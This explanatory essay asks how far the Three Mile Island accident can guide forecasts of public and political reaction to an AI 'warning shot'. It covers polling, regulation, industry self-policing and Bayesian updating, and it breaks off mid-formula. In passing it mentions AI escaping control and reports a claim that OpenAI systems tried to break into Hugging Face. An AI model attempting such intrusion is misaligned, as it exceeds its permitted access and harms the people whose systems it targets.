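# Forecasting public reaction to AI accidents from a single historical case

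## The question, and a forecast that raised it

Forecasts of how people would react to a serious AI accident usually start with an older technology that once frightened people, and assume the public and the government would respond to AI as they did then. They often rely on a single event, commonly the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. By most estimates the physical harm was minor, but support for nuclear power fell and the federal government reorganised the agency that regulated it.

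A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, is an unusually explicit example of the method. Its author, a summer research fellow who spent about 50 hours on the project, wanted to know how Americans might respond to a warning shot: an event in which AI visibly causes or reveals serious danger without causing a global catastrophe. The author drew lessons from Three Mile Island and put a probability on each of five claims:

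- Warning shots can influence the public quickly and strongly (95%).
- The public's response depends less on the size of the accident than on earlier discussion of the risk (fiction included), media coverage and attitudes to whoever was responsible (90%).
- Confusion about the technology may stop people from seeing the threat beforehand, and may then make them more afraid once they do see it (50%).
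- Campaigners are much more likely to make something of a warning shot if they belong to a broader political coalition (85%).
- Legislation passed in response will probably be ineffective by default, partly because the technical problems are hard, though the industry may do better by regulating itself (80%).

Based on these claims, the author advised people in AI governance to find political allies, prepare policy proposals, and influence the media before any accident, perhaps with realistic fiction about an AI takeover. Anyone who followed this advice would spend money and risk their reputation based partly on a reactor accident more than four decades old.

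The author acknowledged that the accident was fairly weak evidence because it was a single case, and that the probabilities were based more on the author's priors than on the history. The post also lists reasons to doubt the comparison. A meltdown probably seems more realistic to most people than an AI that escapes control, American politics has become more partisan since 1979, and the AI industry may have more power to block a law than the nuclear industry had.

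A prior is the probability a forecaster gives a claim before taking the case into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The 95% on the first claim is a posterior. The post gives no matching prior, so a reader can't tell whether studying Three Mile Island moved the author up from 94% or from 60%. If it was 94%, the history is close to decoration. If it was 60%, the history did most of the work, and a reader who doubts the analogy should doubt the number too. (How far a case ought to move a probability is a matter of arithmetic, and depends on how surprising the case would be if the claim were false.)

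The five claims also require very different kinds of evidence. The first is about what the public is capable of, and one clear case is strong evidence that something can happen, at least for reactors, but much weaker evidence of how often it happens. The claim about coalitions is a comparison, so it needs movements with allies and movements without them. The author looked beyond Pennsylvania for these. Anti-nuclear campaigners in Germany and Finland had broad support and largely succeeded, while the French movement lacked it and failed, so "n = 1" slightly understates the evidence for this claim. The claim about confusion is hard to score because it has "may" in both halves, so almost any public reaction would fit it, and it's unclear what the 50% refers to.

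None of the five numbers is the chance that a warning shot leads to a new law, which many readers would want most. The 80% is about how good the legislation would be.

To estimate that chance, a forecaster would normally pick a reference class, a set of past events to treat as alike, and work out the base rate, the share of those events that had the outcome in question. But Three Mile Island belongs to many classes, which give different base rates. The 2022 author noted that several American reactor accidents between the 1950s and the early 1970s drew far less attention, even though some killed people and Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time. A strong public response therefore looks unusual for an American reactor accident, though it looks typical of accidents that people still talk about decades later. The response is a large part of why people still talk about those accidents.

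The 2022 forecast used Three Mile Island because it was one of the few recent technological accidents that set off a widespread public response. That makes it a sensible case for studying how such a response unfolds, but it gives no reason to expect one after the next accident.

Longer lists partly help with this. The research group AI Impacts keeps a catalogue of past warning signs sorted by industry, with grades for each one's harm and its relevance to the problem activists cared about, and a note on the policies that followed. A forecaster could count outcomes in such a list, but its entries are events that somebody used to promote a policy, so an accident that nobody used this way is unlikely to be included.

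The AI side of the comparison is also somewhat vague. One forum post, *Preparing for a warning shot*, defines the term as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", which roughly means that an AI system visibly acts against its makers' intentions and humanity survives. If a criminal used an obedient AI model to black out a city, the blackout would count as a warning shot under the broader definition but not under this one. A forecaster who predicts the reaction to "a warning shot" may be predicting the reaction to a misaligned AI system or to a crime, and people may well blame different parties in each case.

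### What counts as a reaction

"Reaction" is just as ambiguous. It can mean a shift in opinion, where people grow more worried or stop supporting the technology. It can also mean a new law or rule, or a lasting change in the industry, such as safer practice, slower growth or collapse. According to the 2022 author, opinion shifted immediately after Three Mile Island, but the reform of the regulator achieved little, and the industry's own measures worked better.

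People who hope for warning shots tend to treat separate outcomes as one. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* criticizes the hope that AI will cause some small disasters before a big one, that everyone will then see that the people worried about AI were right, and that the world will do what those people suggest. Each of these steps can happen without leading to the next.

AI executives appear to be planning around these gaps. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* summarises an October 2026 Axios report on how the companies were preparing for a disaster. Several insiders expected a major incident within six to 12 months, most likely a large cyberattack. They thought it would turn an already sceptical public against AI and its best-known leaders. Executives reportedly thought serious regulation had little chance of passing at the time, and wanted to influence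 whatever Congress might write after an accident. So they treat the shift in opinion as nearly certain but think they can still shape the law.

A 2026 analysis, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, splits the path from accident to policy into finer steps. Its writers, who want an immediate halt to work on more powerful general AI, argue that a warning shot has to come early enough and be vivid, sudden and surprising to help. The public then has to attribute it to AI and become hostile to further AI development, and a workable policy with well-placed advocates has to be ready. The writers doubt that the hostility would follow in many of the scenarios they consider. After an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, for instance, they think the most likely response is to buy more AI for defence.

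They conclude that quite plausibly no warning shot will produce an appropriate response. This is compatible with the 2022 author's 95%, which is about whether public opinion can move. Their conclusion is about whether governments would restrain AI enough to prevent human extinction, which requires far more than passing a law.

The same slippage explains how COVID-19 can serve as evidence on both sides. The 2026 analysis cites the pandemic as a case of enormous harm, between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, after which societies did surprisingly little to prepare for the next one. Fakti's *AI companies are preparing for a possible catastrophic crisis*, another account of the Axios report, cites the pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis as examples of politicians in Washington setting aside their disputes. Both readings can be right, because politicians can cooperate in one emergency and still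 fail to prepare for the next.

### The choice of case picks the lesson

The number of historical comparisons grew quickly during 2026. People draw different lessons from different cases, and sometimes from the same one.

In September 2026, David Victor, a professor of innovation and public policy at UC San Diego, wrote in the Los Angeles Times about how the nuclear industry responded to Three Mile Island. By his account, nuclear companies realised that bad performance by any one of them would destroy public confidence in them all. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each firm inspected the others' plants. Victor wants the big AI companies to build something similar. He discloses that he sits on the institute's advisory board, so he isn't a neutral judge of how well it worked.

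Victor is recommending this outcome more than predicting it. He thinks none of the AI incidents so far is probably enough to bring about serious self-regulation. In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he said there were "no perfect mirrors" and gave two reasons for caution. He thinks almost every successful case of self-regulation happened because a government was ready to step in, and he sees little sign that Washington is ready now. Also, the lessons from nuclear power are mostly about the risks of operating a technology, whereas some of the danger in AI comes from inventing it. The first reason seems more damaging to the comparison, because if firms police themselves only under threat, Three Mile Island is weak evidence of what they will do without one.

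Others look at the same industry and want firmer rules. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports a former OpenAI safety lead's view that releases of the most advanced models need "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", a lesson that doesn't depend on an accident.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies modern machine learning, prefers the comparison to Chernobyl, the 1986 reactor disaster in Soviet Ukraine. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told the Guardian in November 2026. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hinton means an AI-powered attack on energy systems that takes down power grids or the financial system for an extended period, and that he thinks this might finally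 make world leaders take notice.

Hinton also draws on Three Mile Island. In a Bulgarian newspaper's account of the interview, 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, he compares it to an incident that had already happened, in which OpenAI's systems tried to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. His comparison treats Three Mile Island as a lesser, earlier warning that did not make the world take the danger seriously, whereas the 2022 author took it as proof that a fairly small accident could. Hinton's third comparison is between the practice of releasing AI models first and dealing with the harm later and thalidomide, the 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. This comparison suggests regulating AI as drugs are regulated, and Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* reports his call for a regulator like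 the US Food and Drug Administration, which would make companies show that a model's benefits outweigh its harms before release.

People also draw different lessons from Chernobyl. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist prominent in AI safety, told NDTV in February 2026 that the head of one AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. A few months later, Stephen Casper of MIT told a conference in Beijing that AI did not need its "Chernobyl moment". He didn't elaborate, but a Slovenian news report, *Znanstvenike skrbi, da se bo ponovil Černobil* (2026), took him to mean both the disaster itself and a blow to public opinion that could stall the technology.

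The most drastic forecast comes from Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, who draws on the case of the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned in 1937. In remarks that Futurism repeated in March 2026, he said the disaster "destroyed global interest in airships" and left them "a dead technology". He considers a similar moment a real risk for AI. That would be a bigger change than anything in the 2022 post, which dealt with worried voters and weak statutes. One reason to doubt the forecast is that governments would have a motive to keep the AI industry alive after a disaster. The AI companies in the Axios report worry that a sharp cutback would hurt investment and jobs, because so much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure.

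Each of these people drew a lesson from one memorable event rather than from a count of cases. Someone who already expects a crackdown can always find a disaster that ended in one, just as a sceptic can point to the pandemic. Prior belief may therefore affect the forecast twice, first when the forecaster picks the case and again when they choose a number. The 2022 author did at least acknowledge that prior belief affected the number.

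Anyone forecasting from Three Mile Island, or from any other single event, has to work out what one case can show, how to turn it into a probability, and how much of that probability they already assigned before looking at the case.

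## What happened after Three Mile Island

The accident began on the morning of 28 March 1979, in the newer of two reactors on an island in the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. No instrument showed clearly that the valve was open or how much water still covered the fuel, and a misleading reading led the operators to worry about having too much water when they had too little. About half the core melted. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, tells the story in detail. (J. Samuel Walker worked as a historian for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, the federal agency in charge of reactor safety, which may be one reason he judges its officials fairly kindly.)

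For five days officials poorly understood what was happening inside the reactor. On Friday the governor, Richard Thornburgh, advised pregnant women and preschool children nearby to leave. On Saturday the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told reporters that an evacuation out to 20 miles might be necessary. His agency feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor could burn or explode. By Sunday afternoon its experts had realised that the bubble could not burn or explode because it contained no free oxygen.

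Very little dangerous radiation escaped. Federal experts estimated that nobody off the site received as much as 100 millirems, a fifth of the yearly limit for the public. They projected about one extra cancer death among people living within 50 miles. Most later studies of local residents found no clear rise in cancer, though a team from the University of North Carolina disputed this in 1997.

Nobody knew in 1979 that the core had melted. Strong evidence came only in 1985, and Walker thinks officials would have ordered a full evacuation if they had known. The public was therefore reacting to an accident that seemed less severe than it was, and to experts who were visibly confused.

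### How far opinion fell

Support for building reactors dropped within days, though the size of the drop depends on the poll. Walker gives three comparisons:

| Poll and question | Support before | Support after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times–CBS: more nuclear plants | 69% (July 1977) | 46% (April 1979) | 23 points |
| New York Times–CBS: a plant in your community | 55% (July 1977) | 38% (April 1979) | 17 points |
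| Harris: more nuclear plants | 57% (October 1978) | 52% (April 1979) | 5 points |

The New York Times–CBS comparisons start 20 months before the accident, so they include the effects of everything else that turned people against nuclear power in that time. The Harris comparison starts less than six months before the accident. Question wording probably explains little of the gap between the two results on building more plants, since one pollster asked whether people "approve or disapprove" and the other whether they "favor or oppose".

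Opposition was already growing before the accident. *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, reviews more than 40 polls. It cites a Harris poll from October 1978 in which 56% opposed a nuclear plant in their own community and 35% favoured one. Just after the accident, the New York Times–CBS poll found 56% opposed and 38% in favour. Different pollsters ran these polls, so the match could be partly luck, but it suggests that most of the 17-point fall shown in the table happened before the accident.

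Another version has support falling from about 60% to about 45%. The 60% matches the average in *Understanding Public Perspectives on Nuclear Energy* (1978), a Pacific Northwest Laboratory review of national polls taken mostly in 1975 and 1976. Individual polls ranged from 45% to 80%. The 45% is close to the New York Times–CBS result of 46%, so the two versions differ mainly in where support started.

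The best baseline for measuring the accident's effect is the last poll before it, in which Harris found 57% support. Support then fell to somewhere between 52% and the mid-40s. The range is wide because Walker's figures for Harris's first poll after the accident show supporters ten points ahead, while in the series that Resources describes, their lead shrank from 26 points to one. The one-point lead presumably comes from a later Harris poll that spring.

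Supporters' lead in the Harris series had partly recovered, to 19 points, by August 1979. It disappeared again in the autumn, when a presidential commission published a harsh report on the accident. Two polls in October and November showed opponents ahead. By January 1980 the lead was back to 12 points, a little under half of what it had been before the accident. The second drop is hard to explain if we treat the accident as one event with one effect, because nothing new had happened at the reactor.

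The accident also changed people's views of reactor safety less than one might expect. In October 1978 and again the week after the accident, Harris asked people how safe nuclear plants were. The share answering "not so safe" rose by only two points, to 30%, and the share answering "very safe" or "somewhat safe" also rose, because fewer people were undecided. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a poll in which 42% said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power and another 42% said it had not affected their opinion.

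On some poll questions, wording affected the answers more than the accident did. Twelve questions in the polls that Resources reviewed linked new plants to a statement about safety, and opposition varied by 40 points depending on how much reassurance the question offered. Between 67% and 75% approved of pausing construction until the safety questions were answered. Only 21% to 26% objected to licensing more plants if the government insisted on better safety standards, so campaigners on either side could have quoted a large majority.

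### The next four decades

The longer polling record is harder to interpret. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, who reviewed three decades of nuclear polling with Riley Dunlap in 1994, later summarized the longest series in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*. In his summary, a vast majority supported nuclear power before Three Mile Island, the public became ambivalent after it, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 turned that ambivalence into firm opposition. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports a different reading from Rosa, in which opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, much of the change coincided with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and Chernobyl had little effect.

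In both accounts, Three Mile Island left the public divided rather than hostile. They disagree about why a majority came to oppose nuclear power. If the second is right, much of the damage to the industry's reputation came from worries about missiles. But the second account is hard to reconcile with a May 1986 poll that Walker cites, in which 78% opposed new plants, so the first may be closer to the truth.

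Support also fell in years without a major accident in the United States. An Associated Press poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*, found that 45% of respondents favoured using nuclear power in 1999, ten points fewer than in 1989. In another 1999 poll, which Rosa cites, only 26% wanted to build more plants. People can accept existing reactors and still not want new ones, so a forecaster has to compare polls that asked the same question.

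Support for nuclear power has since recovered, though not steadily. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 61% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy in 2025, one point below the 2010 record. In 2019, Gallup found the country split 49% to 49%. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that 59% favoured building more plants, up from 43% in 2020. The 59% figure is about the same as Harris found five months before the accident.

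People are still wary of living near a reactor. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that a record 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53% opposed a plant in their own area. Local opposition has also fallen, from 63% in 2001, but it remains close to the 56% of April 1979. Results still depend on the question, too. Bisconti Research (2026) found that 87% expect nuclear energy to be important in meeting the country's electricity needs, which is much easier to agree to than a reactor nearby.

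A table of cases that includes Three Mile Island has to state when public support for nuclear power was measured. Support was down in April 1979 and had partly recovered by the following January. It was low for much of the next two decades, and by 2025 it was back to roughly its level before the accident.

### What the government did

President Carter announced an independent commission on 5 April, about a week after the accident began. Its chairman was John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, and the White House deliberately left out anyone with strong views for or against nuclear power. The Kemeny Commission took more than 150 depositions and reported at the end of October. It concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures. It mainly criticized shallow operator training, poor communication between companies,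 and the NRC, which it judged unable to keep nuclear power acceptably safe.

The commission made 44 recommendations, and Carter's staff and the agencies involved fully endorsed 38 of them. A proposal to call for a moratorium on new construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of the commission's members. The commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter's advisers opposed this, partly because key members of Congress did not support it. Carter proposed strengthening the chairman's powers instead. He also replaced Hendrie as chairman, though Hendrie stayed on as a commissioner.

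The NRC made many changes on its own authority. It paused licensing while it worked out what reforms it needed. It installed direct telephone lines to every operating plant, created an office to study operating data for early signs of trouble, and sped up a programme that put full-time inspectors at plants. It also tightened the requirements for senior operators. In August 1980 it ruled that no new plant could start operating without a satisfactory emergency plan, which gave states and towns some power to block a reactor by refusing to cooperate.

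Congress responded more slowly and made smaller changes. In July 1979 the Senate three times narrowly rejected proposals to let the NRC supply emergency plans for states that would not write their own. In June 1980 Congress passed Public Law 96-295, which mainly authorised the NRC's budget but also required an adequate emergency plan from a state, a local government or the utility itself before a new plant could be licensed to operate.

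Whether Three Mile Island "led to a new law" depends on which laws count. The answer is yes if any statute counts, since Congress passed one about 15 months after the accident, but no if the law had to create a new regulator or impose a ban. Most changes at the plants came through agency rules, which a forecast about Congress would not cover.

### What the industry did

The chief executives of the nuclear utilities set up a joint committee within two weeks of the accident. The best-known organization they created was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the inspection body that David Victor holds up as a model for AI companies. INPO opened in January 1980 with an annual budget of $11 million and plans for a staff of 200. It set standards, rated each plant against them and relied on peer pressure among executives, an approach one scholar called "management by embarrassment".

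Walker reports that industry leaders wanted better management both to improve safety and to limit the role the NRC might take on. This supports Victor's own caution that firms tend to regulate themselves when a regulator is ready to step in.

American reactors produced power 50% to 60% of the time in the 1970s and 70% of the time a decade later. Emergency shutdowns, safety system failures and workers' radiation doses all fell after the mid-1980s. The 2022 forum author credited the industry's measures more than the regulator's for these improvements, but Walker's account gives less reason to separate their effects, because both sets of reforms began at about the same time and dealt with many of the same weaknesses. In 1987, for example, it emerged that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. The NRC shut the plant for two years, and INPO pressed the utility's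 board into replacing its top executives. It's hard to say how much INPO's pressure would have achieved without the shutdown.

### Did the accident stop reactor building?

Many people believe that the Three Mile Island accident stopped the growth of nuclear power in the United States. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quotes the journalist Henry Fairlie, who wrote that American nuclear power had been "almost paralyzed" since the accident, largely because of scare coverage. If they were right, the accident would be an important precedent for AI, because a single event that killed nobody at the time would have halted a large and growing industry.

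The nuclear industry had stopped growing well before 1979. Utilities ordered a record 44 reactors in 1973. Then the oil embargo pushed up fuel prices and inflation, borrowing became more expensive, and demand for electricity grew much more slowly than the utilities had expected. By late 1975 they had cancelled nine nuclear units and postponed 122 of the 191 then planned or under construction. They ordered only 11 reactors from 1975 to 1978. In March 1978, a year before the accident, Business Week suggested that the industry might collapse within ten years.

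The energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman (2011) tested the popular belief against construction records in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*. They found that about 40% of reactor cancellations came before 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. The last order came in 1978, so there were few new orders left for the accident to stop.

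They also point to conditions that had nothing to do with the accident:

- Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year in the 1960s. From the late 1970s it grew by about 3%.
- Utilities normally keep 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak demand. From 1975 to 1984 they had between 30% and 41%.
- Interest rates peaked at around 20% soon after the accident, which was very hard on an industry that borrows heavily for years before it sells any power.
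- A 1978 law opened electricity generation to independent companies. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner, argues that this ended nuclear construction by making investors bear risks that utilities had passed on to their customers.

There is also evidence that the accident hurt the nuclear industry. About 60% of cancellations came in 1979 or later. Walker says the NRC's new rules added significantly to the cost of plants already under construction, and Koomey and Hultman accept that the rules raised costs and caused delays to some degree. In their data, reactors started in 1973 and 1974 took much longer to build than earlier ones. Those reactors would have been partly built when the new rules arrived, and design changes are especially expensive at that stage. One industry leader said that no utility executive would consider ordering a reactor unless he wanted to be "certified or committed".

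Neither side can observe how the 1980s would have gone without the accident. Utilities were already cancelling orders before Three Mile Island, so the accident didn't start the decline, but that doesn't establish how many of the later cancellations would have happened anyway. Utilities cancelled every order placed after 1973, but some of those cancellations came after the accident and could be partly its result, which makes them weaker evidence. Showing that the new rules were expensive also doesn't prove that utilities would have bought cheaper reactors when they already had far more capacity than they needed.

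Koomey and Hultman say that the exact division of blame will probably never be known. Their conclusion that the other factors together mattered more is a judgement, but the spare capacity makes it fairly persuasive up to 1984. The spare capacity is weaker evidence about later years, when demand might have caught up and the country might have started ordering plants again if not for the memory of Three Mile Island. They suggest comparing construction times across states with faster and slower growth in demand, which would help isolate the accident's effect on plants already under way but not on orders that were never placed. Hultman and Koomey (2013) repeated the 40% figure and again stressed the industry's economic troubles in *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

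The accident's effect on its own site is much clearer. Removing the damaged fuel took until 1990, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion. The undamaged reactor next door, which was closed for refuelling on the day of the accident, stayed shut until October 1985. The accident was not the only cause of that delay, because the discovery that two shift supervisors had cheated on their licensing exams added to it.

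For a forecast about AI, INPO is a better example of lasting industry change than the end of reactor orders. Its founders created it in direct response to the accident and said so. The collapse in orders mainly suggests that an accident does more damage to an industry already in trouble. The AI industry of 2026, with its enormous investment, is in a very different position from the utilities of 1979.

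### Why the reaction was so strong

*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown and a utility that covers it up, opened in more than 600 cinemas on 16 March 1979. It was already a hit when the accident happened 12 days later. In one scene, a physicist warns that a meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania", the state where Three Mile Island is located, permanently uninhabitable.

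Walker thinks the accident magnified the film's impact. The film may also have magnified the accident's impact, but the polls can't confirm this. Harris's last survey before the accident was in October 1978 and its next was in April 1979, so the fall between them includes the effects of both the film and the accident.

The confusion among officials probably mattered too. Besides the mistake about the hydrogen bubble, the NRC's staff angered the governor by recommending an evacuation on the Friday. In a survey of local households that summer, 60% called the utility's statements "totally useless". Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner at the time, later said that the sight of "men in white coats standing around and scratching their heads" shook the public most.

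But local trust in the government later fell. In April 1979, 69% of people living near the plant approved of how the government had managed the emergency. By the following March, only 32% did. In between, the public had read transcripts of the NRC's private meetings and two scathing official reports, and had learned that the utility planned to release radioactive gas during the cleanup. Much of the anger seems to have come from what people learned after the danger had passed.

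A third possible explanation is news coverage. Alan Mazur, a professor of public affairs at Syracuse University, argued that opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the amount of reporting on them. The dip in support when the Kemeny Commission reported fits this. But heavy coverage can't be enough by itself. The accident was news around the world, yet Resources' *The accident heard around the world* describes very different shifts in opinion from one country to another.

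Nuclear power was also already controversial when the accident happened. Its opponents had lawyers, scientists and a celebrity, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, on their side. By one estimate, print coverage of nuclear issues had grown by 400% between 1972 and 1976. Less than six weeks after the accident, at least 65,000 people came to an anti-nuclear rally in Washington.

Two earlier reactor accidents caused nothing like the reaction of 1979. In January 1961 an explosion at SL-1, a small army reactor in Idaho, killed its three operators. In October 1966 some of the fuel melted at Fermi 1, a commercial reactor near Detroit. In a 1960 national survey, 64% favoured using nuclear power for electricity and only 6% opposed it, and no national movement existed to take up either accident. This fits the claim made in 2022 that earlier discussion of a risk matters more than the size of the accident.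 It also fits a simpler explanation, that nobody told families near those reactors they might have to leave home.

The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama fits the theory about earlier discussion less well. By then the anti-nuclear movement was well organised and the press was interested. Koomey and Hultman count the fire among the events that damaged the industry's credibility, but it didn't lead to a presidential commission or a mass rally, so public debate beforehand was evidently not enough to produce a reaction on that scale.

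The closest match to Three Mile Island came in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where events began in much the same way. An operator closed a valve in time to stop the loss of cooling water. Neither the reactor's manufacturer nor the NRC effectively warned other plants, though according to the Kemeny Commission, such a warning could have prevented the accident in Pennsylvania. The flaw was just as dangerous in 1977, but the public had seen nothing to react to.

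## How much one case should change a probability

The 95% in the 2022 post is the probability that a warning shot can influence the public quickly and strongly. One case can be strong evidence for this claim because it is about what can happen. Three Mile Island is a good answer to people who see COVID-19 as a sign that the public pays too little attention to react strongly.

The author had good reasons to leave 5% for doubt. Support fell by between 5 and about 12 points, and a reader could fairly say that a 5-point drop is too small to count as "strongly". The accident also proves the point only for reactors in 1979. Someone who was 99% sure that a reactor accident can move the public, and 96% sure that an AI accident can if a reactor accident can, would be about 95% sure that an AI accident can. Most of that person's doubt is about whether the finding applies to AI, and further study of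 the Pennsylvania accident would not reduce that doubt.

The claim that a warning shot can move the public is compatible with almost any frequency. It would be true if the public reacted strongly to half of all serious accidents or to only one in 200. A 95% probability that the claim is true therefore doesn't mean that the next warning shot has a 95% chance of moving the public.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

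For claims that a single case can't settle, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and one of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change the forecaster's probability, however vivid it is.

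The 2022 post gives a 90% probability to the claim that an accident's size matters less than factors like earlier discussion and media coverage. Its evidence is Three Mile Island, a small accident that caused a strong reaction soon after *The China Syndrome* opened. As an illustration, such a case might have a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, though the post gives neither number. The second number is as high as 0.5 because Three Mile Island did not look small while officials were discussing an evacuation. People who think size matters most can therefore explain the reaction too, even though they would expect most small accidents to get little attention.

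The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. To finish at odds of 9 to 1, the author must have started at 9 ÷ 1.6, or about 5.6 to 1, a probability of 85%. On these numbers, Three Mile Island raised the author's probability by five points, to 90%, and the rest came from earlier beliefs, much as the author said.

| Probability of the case if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Starting point needed to finish at 90% | Finishing point from a start of 50% |
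|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 85% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 69% | 80% |
| 0.09 | 9 | 50% | 90% |

All three rows keep the 0.8 and change only the probability of the case if the claim is false. Forecasters rarely state that probability. People can easily tell a story in which the claim is true and the accident unfolds as it did, and those who find the story convincing often forget to ask how well the accident fits the opposite claim.

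Likelihood ratios from separate cases multiply, so weak cases can add up. Five cases with a ratio of 1.6 each would raise a probability from 50% to just over 90%. But this only works if the cases are independent of each other once we know whether the claim is true. The accidents at SL-1 and Fermi 1 both happened before there was a national anti-nuclear movement, so they may have drawn little public reaction for the same reason. Multiplying their ratios would overstate how much evidence they provide together.

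### From one reaction to a frequency

Most forecasts need a frequency. If serious accidents of some kind provoke a strong reaction in a share *p* of cases, a forecaster who doesn't know *p* can spread their belief over all the values from 0 to 1. The usual way to do this is with a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). It behaves roughly as if the forecaster had already seen *a* strong reactions and *b* weak ones, so the chance of a strong reaction next time is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). After *s* strong reactions in *n* new cases, the forecaster adds the new counts to the old ones:

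chance of a strong reaction next time = (*a* + *s*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*)

This is the Beta-binomial rule. With *a* = *b* = 1 the prior is uniform, meaning every value of *p* is equally likely at the start, and the rule becomes (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Pierre-Simon Laplace derived this special case, the rule of succession, while asking how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow. The astronomer Madore (2010) points out in *Sigma One* that the rule gives the first sunrise a probability of 50% and the second, after one observation, about 67%.

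Three forecasters who start with different priors and then observe one strong reaction will end up far apart:

| Prior | Chance before the case | Chance after one strong reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 67% |
| Beta(3, 7) | 30% | 36% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 18% |

The case moves all three in the same direction but slightly widens their disagreement, from 40 points to 49. Bringing them into agreement would take many more cases.

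The 67% also doesn't show how uncertain the first forecaster is. With a uniform prior and one strong reaction observed, there is a 90% chance that the true frequency lies between 22% and 97%, and a one in four chance that most accidents of this kind provoke no strong reaction.

How much one case should change a probability depends on how much evidence the prior already contains. *Hi3+3* (2020), a statistical design for drug dose-finding trials, treats a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior as equivalent to *a* + *b* observations. Beta(1, 9) and Beta(10, 90) both give a 10% probability of a strong reaction, but the first is equivalent to ten observations and the second to a hundred. Observing one strong reaction raises the first to 18% and the second only to 11%. If a forecaster reports "10%" without saying how firmly they hold it, readers can't work out how much a new case should change it.

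The rule also needs a yes or no for each case, and the answer for Three Mile Island depends on the outcome being forecast. Public opinion shifted and the industry changed lastingly, but no major new law, such as a ban, followed. A forecaster with a uniform prior on each question should therefore go from 50% to 67% on opinion and on industry change, and from 50% to 33% on a major new law. People who cite the accident as a reason to expect tough legislation are mistaken, because it makes such legislation less likely under this rule.

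### Counting a case as less than one

All of this treats the reactor accident as a full observation of the kind of event being forecast. Few people would accept that for AI, so the forecaster can count the case as a fraction of an observation by giving it a relevance weight *w* between 0 and 1.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they want to add patients from an old trial to a new one. A standard solution, which *From priors to performance* (2026) credits to Ibrahim and Chen in 2000, is the power prior. It raises the likelihood of the old data to the power *w*. One strong reaction would normally multiply the forecaster's belief in each frequency *p* by *p* itself. With the weight, it multiplies that belief by *p* to the power *w*. If *w* is 0, that factor is 1 for every frequency and nothing changes. If *w* is 1, the old case counts in full. For yes-or-no outcomes this leads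 to a simple formula:

chance of a strong reaction next time = (*a* + *w* × *s*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *w* × *n*)

At a weight of 0.3, one strong reaction raises the probability under a uniform prior from 50% to 57%, compared with 67% at full weight. Under Beta(3, 7) the probability rises from 30% to 32%, and under Beta(1, 9) it rises from 10% to 13%. A sceptic who thinks reactors are a fairly poor guide to AI can therefore take Three Mile Island into account and barely change their forecast.

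Each case can have its own weight. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026), a review of these methods in medicine, gives a version of the power prior with a separate weight for each source. Suppose a forecaster gives Three Mile Island a weight of 0.3, then adds the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, which caused no reaction on that scale, at the same weight. The two cases cancel out, and the probability, starting from a uniform prior, returns to exactly 50%.

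Choosing the weight is harder. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived the weight that gives the best predictions on average, using a standard penalty for giving low probability to what then happens. For a yes-or-no outcome it is:

best weight = 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × *N* × *D*)

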